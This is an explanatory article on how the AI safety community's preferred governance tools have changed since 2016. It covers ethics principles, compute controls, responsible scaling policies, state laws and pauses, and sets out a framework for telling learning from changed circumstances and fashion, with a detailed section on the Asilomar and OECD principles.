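# How the AI safety community's favored governance levers have changed since 2016

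## The AI safety community and the governance levers it has backed

AI governance is the study and shaping of the norms, laws, institutions and company practices that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Since about 2016, people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, have taken a particular interest in it. They have changed their minds several times about which part of governance would help most, favoring at different times ethics principles, limits on computing power, company safety policies, state laws and a deliberate slowdown, among other tools.

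### Levers, and what it means to favor one

A governance lever is a tool, such as a rule, an agreement or control of an input, that someone might use to steer AI development from outside the technical work. A licensing law is therefore a lever, unlike a better training method. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* sorts levers by who holds them. Companies can test their own models or give their boards the authority to halt research. Chip makers can build performance caps into their hardware. Legislatures can require licenses, extend liability or pass a ban, and courts can interpret existing law to cover new cases. Some levers act on AI development directly, while others work indirectly by changing what another decision-maker does. For example, a company that publicly admits to being worried may make a legislator's job easier.

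The AI safety community is the loose network of researchers, nonprofits, funders, advocates and company staff whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. It holds very few of these levers itself. A nonprofit cannot license a model or ration chips, but it can persuade the people who can, or its members can go and work for them. The community therefore favors a lever when talented people build careers around it, funders pay for it, advocates ask for it, and working on it earns the respect of colleagues. A lever can have some of these forms of support without the others, as when many people admire the work but few fund it.

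A favored lever usually rests on a theory of change, the chain of steps by which an action is supposed to reduce risk. One such lever is compulsory capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or strategically important, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. Supporters assume that the tests will reveal the ability before release, that the developer will believe the results and act on them, and that no rival will release an equally able model without precautions. If any of these assumptions is false, the tests may not protect anyone, even if they are carried out.

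A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days.

### The community in 2016

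A handful of organizations made up most of the community in 2016. The oldest was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others had founded in 2000 under another name. It first aimed to hasten the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. By 2005, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, its staff had realized that such a system might do people great harm and had turned to preventing that harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the concern to a much wider public. The Future of Life Institute, which the MIT professor Max Tegmark helped found in 2014, organized conferences and open letters with help from a $10 million gift from Elon Musk.

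Larger sums came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that made AI risk a focus area in 2016. Under Holden Karnofsky it became the field's main funder, with $330 million in grants by 2023. In 2017, according to the online *Timeline of AI safety*, it gave $3.75 million to MIRI, a nonprofit outside the AI industry, and $30 million to OpenAI, which was developing AI itself.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit barely a year old. Like DeepMind, the London company Google had bought in 2014, it aimed to build AGI and employed people who thought AGI might be disastrous. Both labs had personal ties to the safety community from the start. Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, who became the company's first investor. At OpenAI, two researchers from the safety community, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, each led the safety team for a time.

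Most of the community's members came from two overlapping subcultures, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The rationalists had gathered around Yudkowsky's writings and the website LessWrong. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces effective altruism to a charitable-giving pledge that two Oxford philosophers launched in 2009. Effective altruists wanted to calculate where money and careers do the most good, and many of them concluded that the answer was AI risk.

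The community already disagreed about the technology in ways that would shape later arguments over policy. MIRI and the Oxford institute held that alignment, the problem of getting an AI to act on human values, was extremely hard, and that AI progress would probably accelerate sharply at some point. The newer group around Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky thought alignment was more tractable and expected capabilities to grow gradually. Campos and Schiff point out that gradual growth also makes it more feasible to learn about governance along the way. Regulators can correct mistakes made on weak systems before strong ones exist. If MIRI and the Oxford institute are right, regulators may not get a second attempt, and a lever that needs several rounds of correction is worth little.

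Only a minority of the community was interested in governance. Most of the community treated AI risk as a technical problem for researchers to solve. Campos and Schiff contrast this with the environmental and animal welfare movements, which presented their causes as social problems early on and so had something for ordinary people to do.

### The community in 2026

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed this. The following year, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Campos and Schiff, the community had worked mostly on technical research but now shifted much of its attention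 to policy, and Open Philanthropy quickly expanded its policy grants. At the same time, investors were putting large sums into the AI companies, which could offer researchers high salaries and access to the best models that no nonprofit could match.

Few of the organizations active in 2016 still play the same role. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. MIRI, which used to focus on mathematical research, now promotes a draft international treaty. Open Philanthropy has renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Amodei left OpenAI and in 2021 started Anthropic, now a leading developer of frontier models. Christiano set up a research nonprofit that later spun off an organization to test AI companies' models.

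Much of the community now works inside AI companies. Forlini reports that many effective altruists have gravitated to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, drawn in particular by safety work. They are still a small minority of the staff there. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, gives the count as roughly 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. The companies share no definition of safety work, so the count is reliable only to an order of magnitude. It also leaves out employees who joined because of safety but ended up doing other work.

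AI safety groups and individual donors have also put money into congressional races, spending $48 million on the 2026 races by mid-October of that year, according to Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Some of the donors were researchers at AI companies. How much of the money came from the safety community depends on which groups count as part of it. Curi's total includes spending by Guardrails Alliance, a group with backing from tech workers. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, instead places that group among the "AI Populists", who object mainly to who controls the technology, and keeps the safety label for the network around Public First Action, a nonprofit to which Anthropic gave $40 million.

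The move to Washington is also less complete than the sums suggest. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, written after a conference there in November 2026, ethanelasky (2026) complained that safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area still treat legislation as beyond their control and end conversations about competition between the companies with "well I guess we need more regulation." Political prominence has also brought enemies. Forlini reports that by September 2026, officials in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism by name.

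*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices in the argument over AI, and Gage counts six factions, though outsiders often see only two camps. The AI ethics movement is the closest to the safety community and the most often confused with it. It focuses on harms from existing systems, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Campos and Schiff think the two groups ought to be natural allies, but the groups have mostly been rivals. This is because many in the ethics movement regard talk of extinction as a distraction, while many in the safety community consider extinction so much worse than other harms that they give those harms little weight.

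### Working with the companies and campaigning against them

The community has never had one plan. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), a widely read essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, reduces its strategies to two. Plan A is a global pause on AI development, hopefully lasting decades. Plan C applies if there is no pause. The companies that take alignment seriously would stay ahead of the rest, stop together shortly before superintelligence, and use whatever lead they have, perhaps two months or six, to make the final system safe. Alexander writes that from the community's beginnings until about 2023, the conventional wisdom was that Plan A had little chance and people should prepare for Plan C. After ChatGPT alerted the public to AI, opinion swung toward Plan A. This is one participant's recollection, in an essay arguing that the swing has gone too far. But even on his account, people were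 pursuing both plans in both periods.

The two plans require different levers and different relationships with the industry. Plan A requires public pressure, informed politicians and a way to check that nobody is cheating, while Plan C requires allies inside the leading companies. People who work with the companies argue that most AI research happens there, that it is better for a careful developer to lead than a careless one, and that safety researchers need the best models to study. Their opponents answer that OpenAI and Anthropic, whatever their founders intended, have done more than anyone to speed up the race.

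Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI shows why the dispute is so hard to settle. Critics say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so accelerated AI progress. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised money from other backers, or slightly earlier than it did, and that the grant may have given the foundation some influence over how seriously OpenAI took safety. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can check. People's positions also depend on how hard they think alignment is. Campos and Schiff observe that those who expect language models to take over much of the safety research tend to view the companies' approach more favorably. Those who think the problem is far harder want development to stop until somebody has a solution.

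By late 2026 the dispute had become sharp and public. Alexander's essay argued against a position he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which holds that a safety-minded company should stop regardless of what its rivals do and that its worried employees should resign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied: "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." He added that the practical differences were smaller than they looked, since Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, compared Plan C to the openly nationalist case for winning the AI race, arguing that in both, a group that considers itself the good side builds the dangerous thing first. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*,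 made the complaint about the movement as a whole.

The last charge has some merit even if nobody acted in bad faith. When funders, campaigners and company staff belong to the same social circles, Campos and Schiff note, core organizations may find it hard to fund work that the companies would see as hostile. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, says that groups that organize the public have had far less money than the rest of the field. Gates used to run such a group and is asking for donations, but the claim is consistent with Campos and Schiff's point. Reluctance to involve the public also has other sources. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, reports that colleagues worry a lot about excessive regulation and see the public as a wild force they might regret waking. She disagrees on both points.

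A person's employer doesn't reliably show which side they are on. Curi found an OpenAI researcher among the donors to the safety side's election spending, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding Leading the Future, a political committee on the industry's side. Brockman then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff revolted.

### The levers in outline

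The years below are approximate, and several levers were in favor at once.

| Lever | Most favored | The hope | Emblematic document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics principles | 2016–2019 | Developers who agree on principles early will act on them later | Asilomar AI Principles (2017) |
| Research before advocacy | 2017–2020 | Understanding the problem first will prevent harmful policy | Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) |
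| Control of computing power | 2021–2024 | Whoever controls advanced chips can limit who builds advanced AI | *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) |
| Compute thresholds in law | 2023–2024 | A count of operations will pick out the models that need oversight | US executive order on AI (2023) |
| Evaluations and responsible scaling policies | 2023–2024 | Tests will reveal danger in time for companies to keep their promises | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) |
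| State laws | 2024–2026 | States can bind developers while Congress does not | California's SB 1047 (2024) |
| International institutions and agreements | 2023–2025 | Governments that share a danger can agree on limits | Bletchley Declaration (2023) |
| Preparing for AI that speeds up AI research | 2025–2026 | Plans made in advance will keep people in control of a sudden acceleration | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) |
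| Pausing and pacing | 2023 (pausing), 2026 (pacing) | Slower growth in capabilities will leave time for safety work | Future of Life Institute's pause letter (2023) |

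## Learning, changed circumstances and fashion as explanations

People may stop favoring a governance lever because they learned that it never worked, because the world changed and it no longer works, or only because their colleagues moved on. These explanations look much the same from outside, since in each case grants, jobs and essays shift to a different lever. The distinction helps predict what the community will do next. A community that has discovered a mistake is unlikely to repeat it, while one that merely followed its own members may return to the same lever five years later with no new reason to expect success.

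### The definitions and the premise test

A change of view counts as learning if it came from new evidence or arguments about something that was already true. It counts as a response to changed circumstances if a true premise became false or a false one became true. It counts as fashion if people changed their view because of what they saw others favor, without revising any premise.

A reader can tell which of these happened by listing the premises that must all hold for the lever to deserve support, then finding the one that people dropped. If it had been false all along, they learned. If it used to be true and became false, circumstances changed. If former supporters still accept every premise, or never went back to check, the explanation is fashion. The test also works for a lever that is gaining support, where people have either accepted a premise they used to reject or simply joined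 in.

The premises have to be specific, because nobody can say when one as vague as "governments will act" stopped being true. The list also has to include the premise that no other use of the same money and people would reduce risk more, because people can abandon a lever that still works when a better one appears.

Suppose a research institute, a lobbying group and a foundation all support a law requiring developers to have a license to train very large AI models. Their case has four premises: most of the danger comes from very large training runs, an agency can detect such runs, the legislature will pass the law, and nothing else would do more good for the same effort. All three organizations then drop the idea in the same month.

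The institute's staff read a study in which engineers show that a developer can hide a large run by splitting it among many small data centers, and could have done so for years. The institute learned that its premise about detection had always been false. The lobbying group's circumstances changed when an election replaced a sympathetic majority with a hostile one. The group still thinks licensing would work, and a month earlier it was right to think the law could pass. The foundation's staff saw the other two stop backing licensing and heard people call it dated. Their files contain no objection to any of the four premises, so the foundation was following fashion.

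All three could publish the same statement, that licensing is no longer the most promising approach, but they would return to it for different reasons. The institute would return if other engineers found a flaw in the study, the lobbying group after a more favorable election, and the foundation when its peers did so. The foundation's staff would have learned too if they had asked the institute for its reasons, read the study and found it convincing, even if they looked only because their peers had left.

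### Policy learning and windows of opportunity

Political scientists have tried to separate similar causes of change in government policy. Hall (1993), in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, uses "social learning" to mean that policymakers deliberately revise their aims or methods because of earlier results or new information. He divides a policy into its goal, the instrument used to pursue it, and the instrument's setting. If the goal is to relieve poverty among the elderly, the instrument might be a pension and the setting its weekly amount. A first-order change alters only the setting, a second-order change also alters the instrument, and a third-order change also alters the goals and their ranking.

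Hall tests this on British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. Each annual budget brought first-order changes. In 1976 the Treasury made a second-order change when it began to control public spending with cash limits, after planning by volume had let spending far exceed plans. The third-order change was the move from Keynesian policy, which used taxes and spending to hold down unemployment, to monetarism, which put low inflation first and relied on controlling the money supply.

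By this scheme, most changes of favored lever in AI governance are second-order, because the goal of preventing a catastrophe stays the same. Moving a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, would be first-order. Giving up on making superintelligence safe and trying to ensure that nobody ever builds it would be closer to third-order. The order describes the size of a change but not its cause, and whether large and small changes have different causes is in dispute. In *Ideas and Policy Change*, Baumgartner (2013) found that patterns in budget changes were so similar at three levels of aggregation that he thinks a single process may produce all three orders.

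Hall's definition also covers more than learning in the narrow sense, since "new information" may concern an old fact or a recent event. Bennett and Howlett's *The lessons of learning* (1992) compares it with the earlier account of Hugh Heclo, who studied social policy in Britain and Sweden. The paper describes Hall's policymakers as working out why some of their initiatives succeeded and others failed, and Heclo's as reacting to a changing environment, to which they must adapt to keep their policies from failing. This distinction is close to the one between learning and changed circumstances.

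Bennett and Howlett also distinguish between officials who learn about their own procedures, networks of specialists who learn about policy instruments, and wider communities whose basic ideas change. If a bill fails and its sponsors conclude that they lobbied the wrong committee, they have learned about campaigning. That lesson does not affect the case for the lever, so it cannot explain a decision to abandon it.

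Political timing can change what advocates do even when nobody's opinion of a lever changes. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a major policy change needs three things at once: attention to a problem, a workable solution, and policymakers with the motive and opportunity to adopt it. He called the moment when all three are present a window of opportunity. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention often moves to another problem before people can design a solution from scratch, so somebody has to prepare one beforehand.

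Legislators will listen to advocates when a policy window is open but not when it is closed, so advocates who switch levers for that reason are responding to changed circumstances. A lever can therefore spend years out of favor without anyone having refuted the arguments for it. It is hard to tell from outside whether a researcher who keeps working on such a lever is behind the fashion or preparing for the next window.

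### Fashion among people who want to be right

Technical fields have fashions, just as clothing does. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, defines a management fashion as a relatively short-lived collective belief that a technique is at the forefront of rational management progress. Consultants, business schools, the business press and celebrated "gurus" spread the belief. His example is the quality circle, a group of workers who meet to discuss how to improve a product. By one estimate, 90% of the Fortune 500 adopted quality circles in the early 1980s. By 1987, more than 80% of the adopters had abandoned them, according to a later survey.

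Abrahamson does not count every rise and fall in a technique's use as fashion. Use can also rise and fall because a regulator requires the technique and later withdraws the requirement, or because the technique solves a problem that later goes away. The premise test would class both cases as changed circumstances.

Abrahamson offers several reasons why management fashions take hold. Managers have to appear rational and up to date even when nobody can measure which methods work, and adopting a new technique lets them do so. Measurement seems at least as hard in AI governance, since no one can count the catastrophes that a policy has prevented. Prestigious firms may also adopt a technique to stand apart from lesser ones, then lose interest once those firms copy it. But managers also adopt fashionable techniques because they have real problems and hope to learn how to solve them, so Abrahamson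 does not regard them as gullible.

Copying others can even be the best use of the evidence a person has. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each person sees what earlier people chose but not the evidence they had. An informational cascade starts when someone's best choice is to follow the people before them, whatever their own evidence suggests.

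Suppose a lever has an even chance of being worth backing, and Ann, Ben and Cara decide in that order whether to back it. Each does some private research, which gives the right answer two times in three, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own result. Ann has only her own result, so she follows it. Ben can infer Ann's result from her choice, but he still follows his own, because even if the two results differ, they cancel out. So whenever Ann and Ben make the same choice, their private results were the same too.

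Now suppose that both back the lever and Cara's research is against it. A favorable result doubles the odds that the lever is good, because it is twice as likely for a good lever as for a bad one, and an unfavorable result halves them. The odds start at 1 to 1, so for Cara they are

1 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 2, or 2 to 1 in favor.

Cara should back the lever even though her own evidence is unfavorable. She would also have backed it if her evidence had been favorable, so others can't tell from her choice what she found. The next person therefore knows no more than she did and copies too, as does everyone after that.

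The chance that Ann and Ben are both right is ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9, and the chance that both are wrong is ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9. So they agree in five cases out of nine and are wrong in one of those five. A thousand people copying them would not lower that error rate. If 101 people instead voted using only their own research, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. When Ann and Ben disagree, their choices cancel out and Cara is in the position Ann started in, so the cascade that eventually forms is still wrong one time in five. In the original model, a person with balanced evidence flips a coin, which makes Ben's choice a less reliable sign of his research and raises the error rate to two in seven.

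Cara is being reasonable when she copies a pair who agree, because this gives her the right answer four times in five, compared with two in three on her own. But later people lose out because they never get to use her evidence. If she published it, they could add it to theirs, and Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a long enough run of contrary evidence would then reverse the crowd's choice. A community that writes down its reasons is better protected against cascades than one that only announces its choices, provided people read the reasons.

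Cascades also break easily. After Ann and Ben agree, the odds in favor are 4 to 1, and they stay there however many people follow. One public study against the lever, no more reliable than a single person's research, cuts them to 2 to 1. The next person whose own research is unfavorable then faces even odds and follows that research, so people are judging for themselves again. A huge swing of opinion after a modest study may therefore reflect how little evidence supported the old consensus more than the strength of the study.

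A crowd can reverse its choice merely because people suspect that the world has changed. In a numerical example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, each person's private signal is right 90% of the time, and there is a 5% chance that the correct choice changes after the hundredth person. The chance that the crowd reverses itself is more than 9.35%, nearly double the chance that the correct choice changes. The claim that circumstances have changed therefore needs checking, even when everyone who makes it is sincere.

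### Cases that strain the definitions

The same evidence can fit either learning or changed circumstances as the explanation for a policy shift. In the 1970s British inflation and unemployment rose together, which Keynesian policymakers had not expected because they relied on a trade-off between the two. Hall calls such events anomalies, and they did much to discredit the Keynesian approach. A monetarist could say that the trade-off had never been dependable and that the 1970s exposed this. A Keynesian could answer that it had worked until conditions changed, for example when oil prices rose in 1974.

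The wording of the premise often settles such cases. Suppose a company promises to hold back dangerous models, then releases one when a rival catches up. The premise "the company keeps its promise" was true until the release, which suggests that circumstances changed. But anyone who relied on the promise needed a stronger premise, that the company would keep it under competitive pressure. If its managers were never willing to do that, the stronger premise was false from the start, and people learned this from the release. If the managers were willing until new owners replaced them, circumstances changed. When an argument depends on how people will behave under pressure, its premise should include that pressure.

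When critics predicted a defeat, the losing side's change of mind looks like learning. If critics of the lobbying group that gave up on licensing after an election had said a year earlier that even the friendly majority would never pass the law, and they were right, then the group's premise that the law could pass was already false before the election. But the critics deserve credit only if they named the premise that would fail and gave a reason that held at the time, because people who predict the defeat of every bill will often be right. Critics may also have predicted that people would lose interest in an idea, which doesn't show that the idea was wrong. Abrahamson reports that in 1985 two researchers, Lawler and Mohrman, foresaw the decline of quality circles, but companies can lose interest in a technique that works well.

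Fashions can be right, and in the example of Ann and Ben they are right four times in five. Later success therefore doesn't show that people had good reasons of their own. Careful study can also mislead people. In 1971 the Bank of England changed its system of monetary control after a long series of studies convinced its officials that the demand for money was stable. They were wrong, and Hall reports that the money supply grew by 60% in 1972–73. He counts such episodes as learning, noting that governments may learn the "wrong" lessons. The strict definition of learning excludes this episode because the officials' new belief was false. "Mistaken learning" is the best name for it, since the officials were persuaded by evidence rather than by their peers.

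### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A dated prediction is the most useful evidence because nobody can adjust it afterward. It shows that someone had raised a particular objection before the lever lost favor. If people knew of the objection for years and moved away from the lever only when a prominent funder did, the objection alone doesn't explain the change well.

Timing also helps distinguish these explanations. An election should affect everyone who was counting on the old legislature at about the same time, including people who never speak to each other. A new study should affect people as they read it. Fashion should spread from prominent people to those who follow them, and it needs no outside event. Organizations take months to change their plans, however, which makes all of these patterns harder to see.

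People who refuse to switch also provide evidence. If they dispute the new study in detail, others could at least have learned from it. If they complain that nobody has answered their arguments, fashion becomes more likely. In Hall's account of Britain, most government economists were nearly as Keynesian in 1979 as in 1970, yet policy became monetarist because journalists and politicians took up the idea and Margaret Thatcher won an election. She then appointed an outside monetarist as the Treasury's chief economic adviser and promoted sympathetic civil servants. An institution can thus change its position while few of its members change their minds. New hires and new grants could have the same effect in a small field with a few large funders, and the premise test would then have to examine the people who chose whom to hire and fund.

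The tone of a debate is weaker evidence. Abrahamson and Fairchild, in *Management Fashion*, found that people discussed a fashionable technique with emotion and enthusiasm while it was rising, and in more reasoned and qualified terms while it was falling. An ordinary fashion cycle would therefore produce sober criticism of a lever that is already losing support. People's reasons for adopting a lever deserve as much attention as their reasons for abandoning it.

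Bennett and Howlett warn that it may be impossible to observe learning apart from the change it is supposed to explain. They recommend archives and interviews, but archives open late, after memories have faded, and interviews with people still in the middle of events have other problems. Participants also have a reason to describe a change of mind as learning, since few people will say they followed the crowd.

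A single episode can also have mixed causes. Ann and Ben used evidence, while everyone after Cara copied, so the same shift is partly learning and partly fashion. Hall, borrowing Heclo's verbs, observes that people in politics "puzzle" over problems and "power" against rivals at the same time. When a study, an election and a prominent defection happen within a few weeks, and any one of them would have been enough to cause a shift, the record may show which premises were false but not which of the three changed people's minds.

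## Ethics principles, 2016 to 2019

An ethics principle for AI is a short, general statement of a value that people should respect when they develop or use AI, for instance that AI systems should be safe. A standard turns the value into something an inspector can check, such as a maximum failure rate on a named test. A commitment is an organization's promise to do something specific, such as running that test before every release. A law makes the test compulsory and penalizes developers who skip it. Principles are the easiest to agree on, because nobody has to decide what counts as safe or who will check.

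### From the Partnership on AI to the OECD

In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Schiff (2026) says AI policy became a field of its own in about 2016. In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that published "tenets" for responsible development. Schiff cites the partnership as an example of the belief that industry is best placed to lead AI innovation and even AI governance.

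The safety community's main contribution was a list of principles from a January 2017 meeting of researchers and company leaders, which the Future of Life Institute held at Asilomar, a conference center in California. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that the organizers distilled a draft from published reports on AI's risks and opportunities, surveyed the attendees and revised it. Small groups then reworked the draft at the meeting, sometimes producing several rival versions of a single principle. The organizers polled the participants on each version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.

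The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) fall under three headings. Five concern research, including one on cooperation between teams to avoid cutting corners on safety. Thirteen concern ethics and values such as privacy, shared prosperity and human control. The last five, on "longer-term issues", reflect the safety community's particular worries and call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks, strict controls on AI that recursively improves itself, and the development of superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. The list has 5,720 signatures.

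DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, IBM, Microsoft, SAP and Sony published their own principles. Governments followed on May 22, 2019, when the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted ten principles with the support of 42 countries. The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls them the first intergovernmental standard on AI, but under the definitions above they are principles rather than a standard because they aren't binding. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's.

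### The contents of 84 lists

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined whether these lists of principles agreed. Their search, which ended on April 23, 2019, found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34, and none came from an African or South American country.

The researchers tagged every relevant passage and grouped the tags into eleven principles. Transparency, the most common, appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. The other principles each appeared in fewer than half of the documents, and solidarity, the least common, appeared in six.

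Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines naming the same principles differed on what those principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to carry them out. For example, removing bias seems to require larger and more varied datasets, while respecting privacy means giving people more control over their data, so a developer who has adopted both principles still doesn't know how much data to collect.

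The 17 documents found through citations show that some drafters had read earlier lists, so the 84 documents are not independent judgments either, and part of the convergence may be copying. The convergence also did little to address extreme risks, the safety community's main concern. Safety shared a category with security, precaution and bodily integrity, and none of the eleven principles was specifically about extreme risks.

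### The case for backing principles

Anyone who backed principles to reduce catastrophic risk had to believe that people could agree on them before AI was powerful and companies had fortunes at stake, that the principles would affect what developers did, and that voluntary norms would later become binding rules.

Early agreement had a precedent at Asilomar, where biologists met in 1975 to set shared standards for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) credit that meeting's openness with prompting public interest and informed discussion among policymakers. They add that AI policy was still flexible because it was young, and would become more rigid as public perceptions and interests settled.

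The 90% threshold in 2017 and the 42 governments in 2019 show that people could agree on a text, but not that they agreed on what it meant. One Asilomar principle advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the list, told the Future of Life Institute that this principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close. He thought that worry distracted from bigger problems such as job loss. Another signatory, Roman Yampolskiy, took the principle to mean that people should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for it.

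### Do agreed words change conduct?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, ran an experiment on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body that first adopted its code in 1972 and was revising it at the time. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer. One group, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The other group read that it rested on the ACM code, and received a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 scenarios, most based on dilemmas programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

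The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled a real dispute in which an engineer had taken self-driving car code home. In that scenario, 41 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics said they would stay late at the office instead of copying data to a personal drive, as did 47 of the 56 who had not seen it (84% in both groups).

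The experiment could still have missed a moderate effect. In a scenario about the duty to report a problem, 71% of professionals with the code chose one option, compared with 59% of those without it, and a gap of that size can easily arise by chance in groups this small. Participants also only said what they would do, and they may act differently in practice. The comparison group had also read an appeal to ethics, so the experiment tested only what a written code adds to such an appeal.

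One result suggests that examples may work better than rules. A scenario about software that cheats a test was modeled on Volkswagen's emissions scandal. None of the 19 students who recognized the scandal would build the software, and students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to. But the study did not control which students knew about the scandal, so those who recognized it may have differed in other ways.

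Earlier research on codes in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues list several studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and others that found no effect. A meta-analysis cited in Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) helps explain the difference. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behavior, and that codes had an effect only when organizations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

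None of this research tested AI principles, and a board deciding whether to delay a model is in a different position from a programmer filling in a questionnaire. But the board has far more money at stake, so there is little reason to expect unenforced principles to influence it more. Principles might still work indirectly, by giving employees a text to hold their employer to. Mittelstadt sees some hope in protests by Google's staff, but notes that employees who put the public first often suffer serious personal consequences.

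### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

In his main argument, Mittelstadt notes that AI principles resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. He accepts that principles have influenced medicine, but argues that they did so with help from institutions that AI development lacks.

Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A company's staff owe that duty to shareholders. Medicine also has centuries of experience of what a good doctor does, and it has revised its rules after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such history. Patrick Lin, a conference attendee quoted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, similarly described Asilomar as standard-setting "in a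 field that has no cohesive identity".

Hospitals also use tested methods for turning values into daily practice, such as ethics committees and precedents from difficult cases. Each AI developer has to choose how to interpret "fairness" or "dignity", and reasonable people choose differently. Finally, a negligent doctor can lose a license or face a malpractice suit, while a software engineer whom the ACM expels can keep working.

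The comparison explains why a code might fail, but it doesn't show whether AI could acquire the missing institutions. Mittelstadt proposes some, such as licensing for developers of high-risk systems. He also concedes that the principles would count as a success if AI ethics led to a regulatory framework with clear duties toward users. His case against them therefore depends heavily on whether nonbinding norms become law.

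### The path from principles into law

Mittelstadt feared that principles would discourage binding law rather than harden into it, because a company's public promise to behave well gives lawmakers a reason not to regulate it. The OECD text is the best evidence against him. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system. Recital 12 of the EU's binding AI Act of 2024 states that the legal definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organizations. The OECD had revised its text in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act.

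A definition determines which systems a law covers, but it doesn't require anyone to be careful or fair. The EU's legislators still had to write the duties and penalties themselves. The OECD's experience shows that a voluntary text can supply language for a law, but it is much weaker evidence that the values in such a text become duties.

The Asilomar principles have had less influence on policy. A California resolution introduced in 2023, summarized in AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, supports all 23 as guiding values for AI policy. Such a resolution expresses the legislature's opinion and requires nothing of developers.

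### A community of two minds

Some of the safety community worked hard on the Asilomar text. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2017) at Cambridge reported that all three of its co-founders spoke or sat on panels at the conference, alongside colleagues from the Future of Humanity Institute. The list could help them even if no developer changed course. A few months before the conference, Baum (2016) observed that many AI researchers had reacted badly to talk of superintelligence. Now about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed a document that mentioned existential risk a few lines below privacy, which made existential risk easier to raise in mainstream settings.

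Others in the community gave little weight to near-term harms, so they had less reason to care about principles on privacy or judicial transparency. On that view, negotiating such principles took time away from alignment work.

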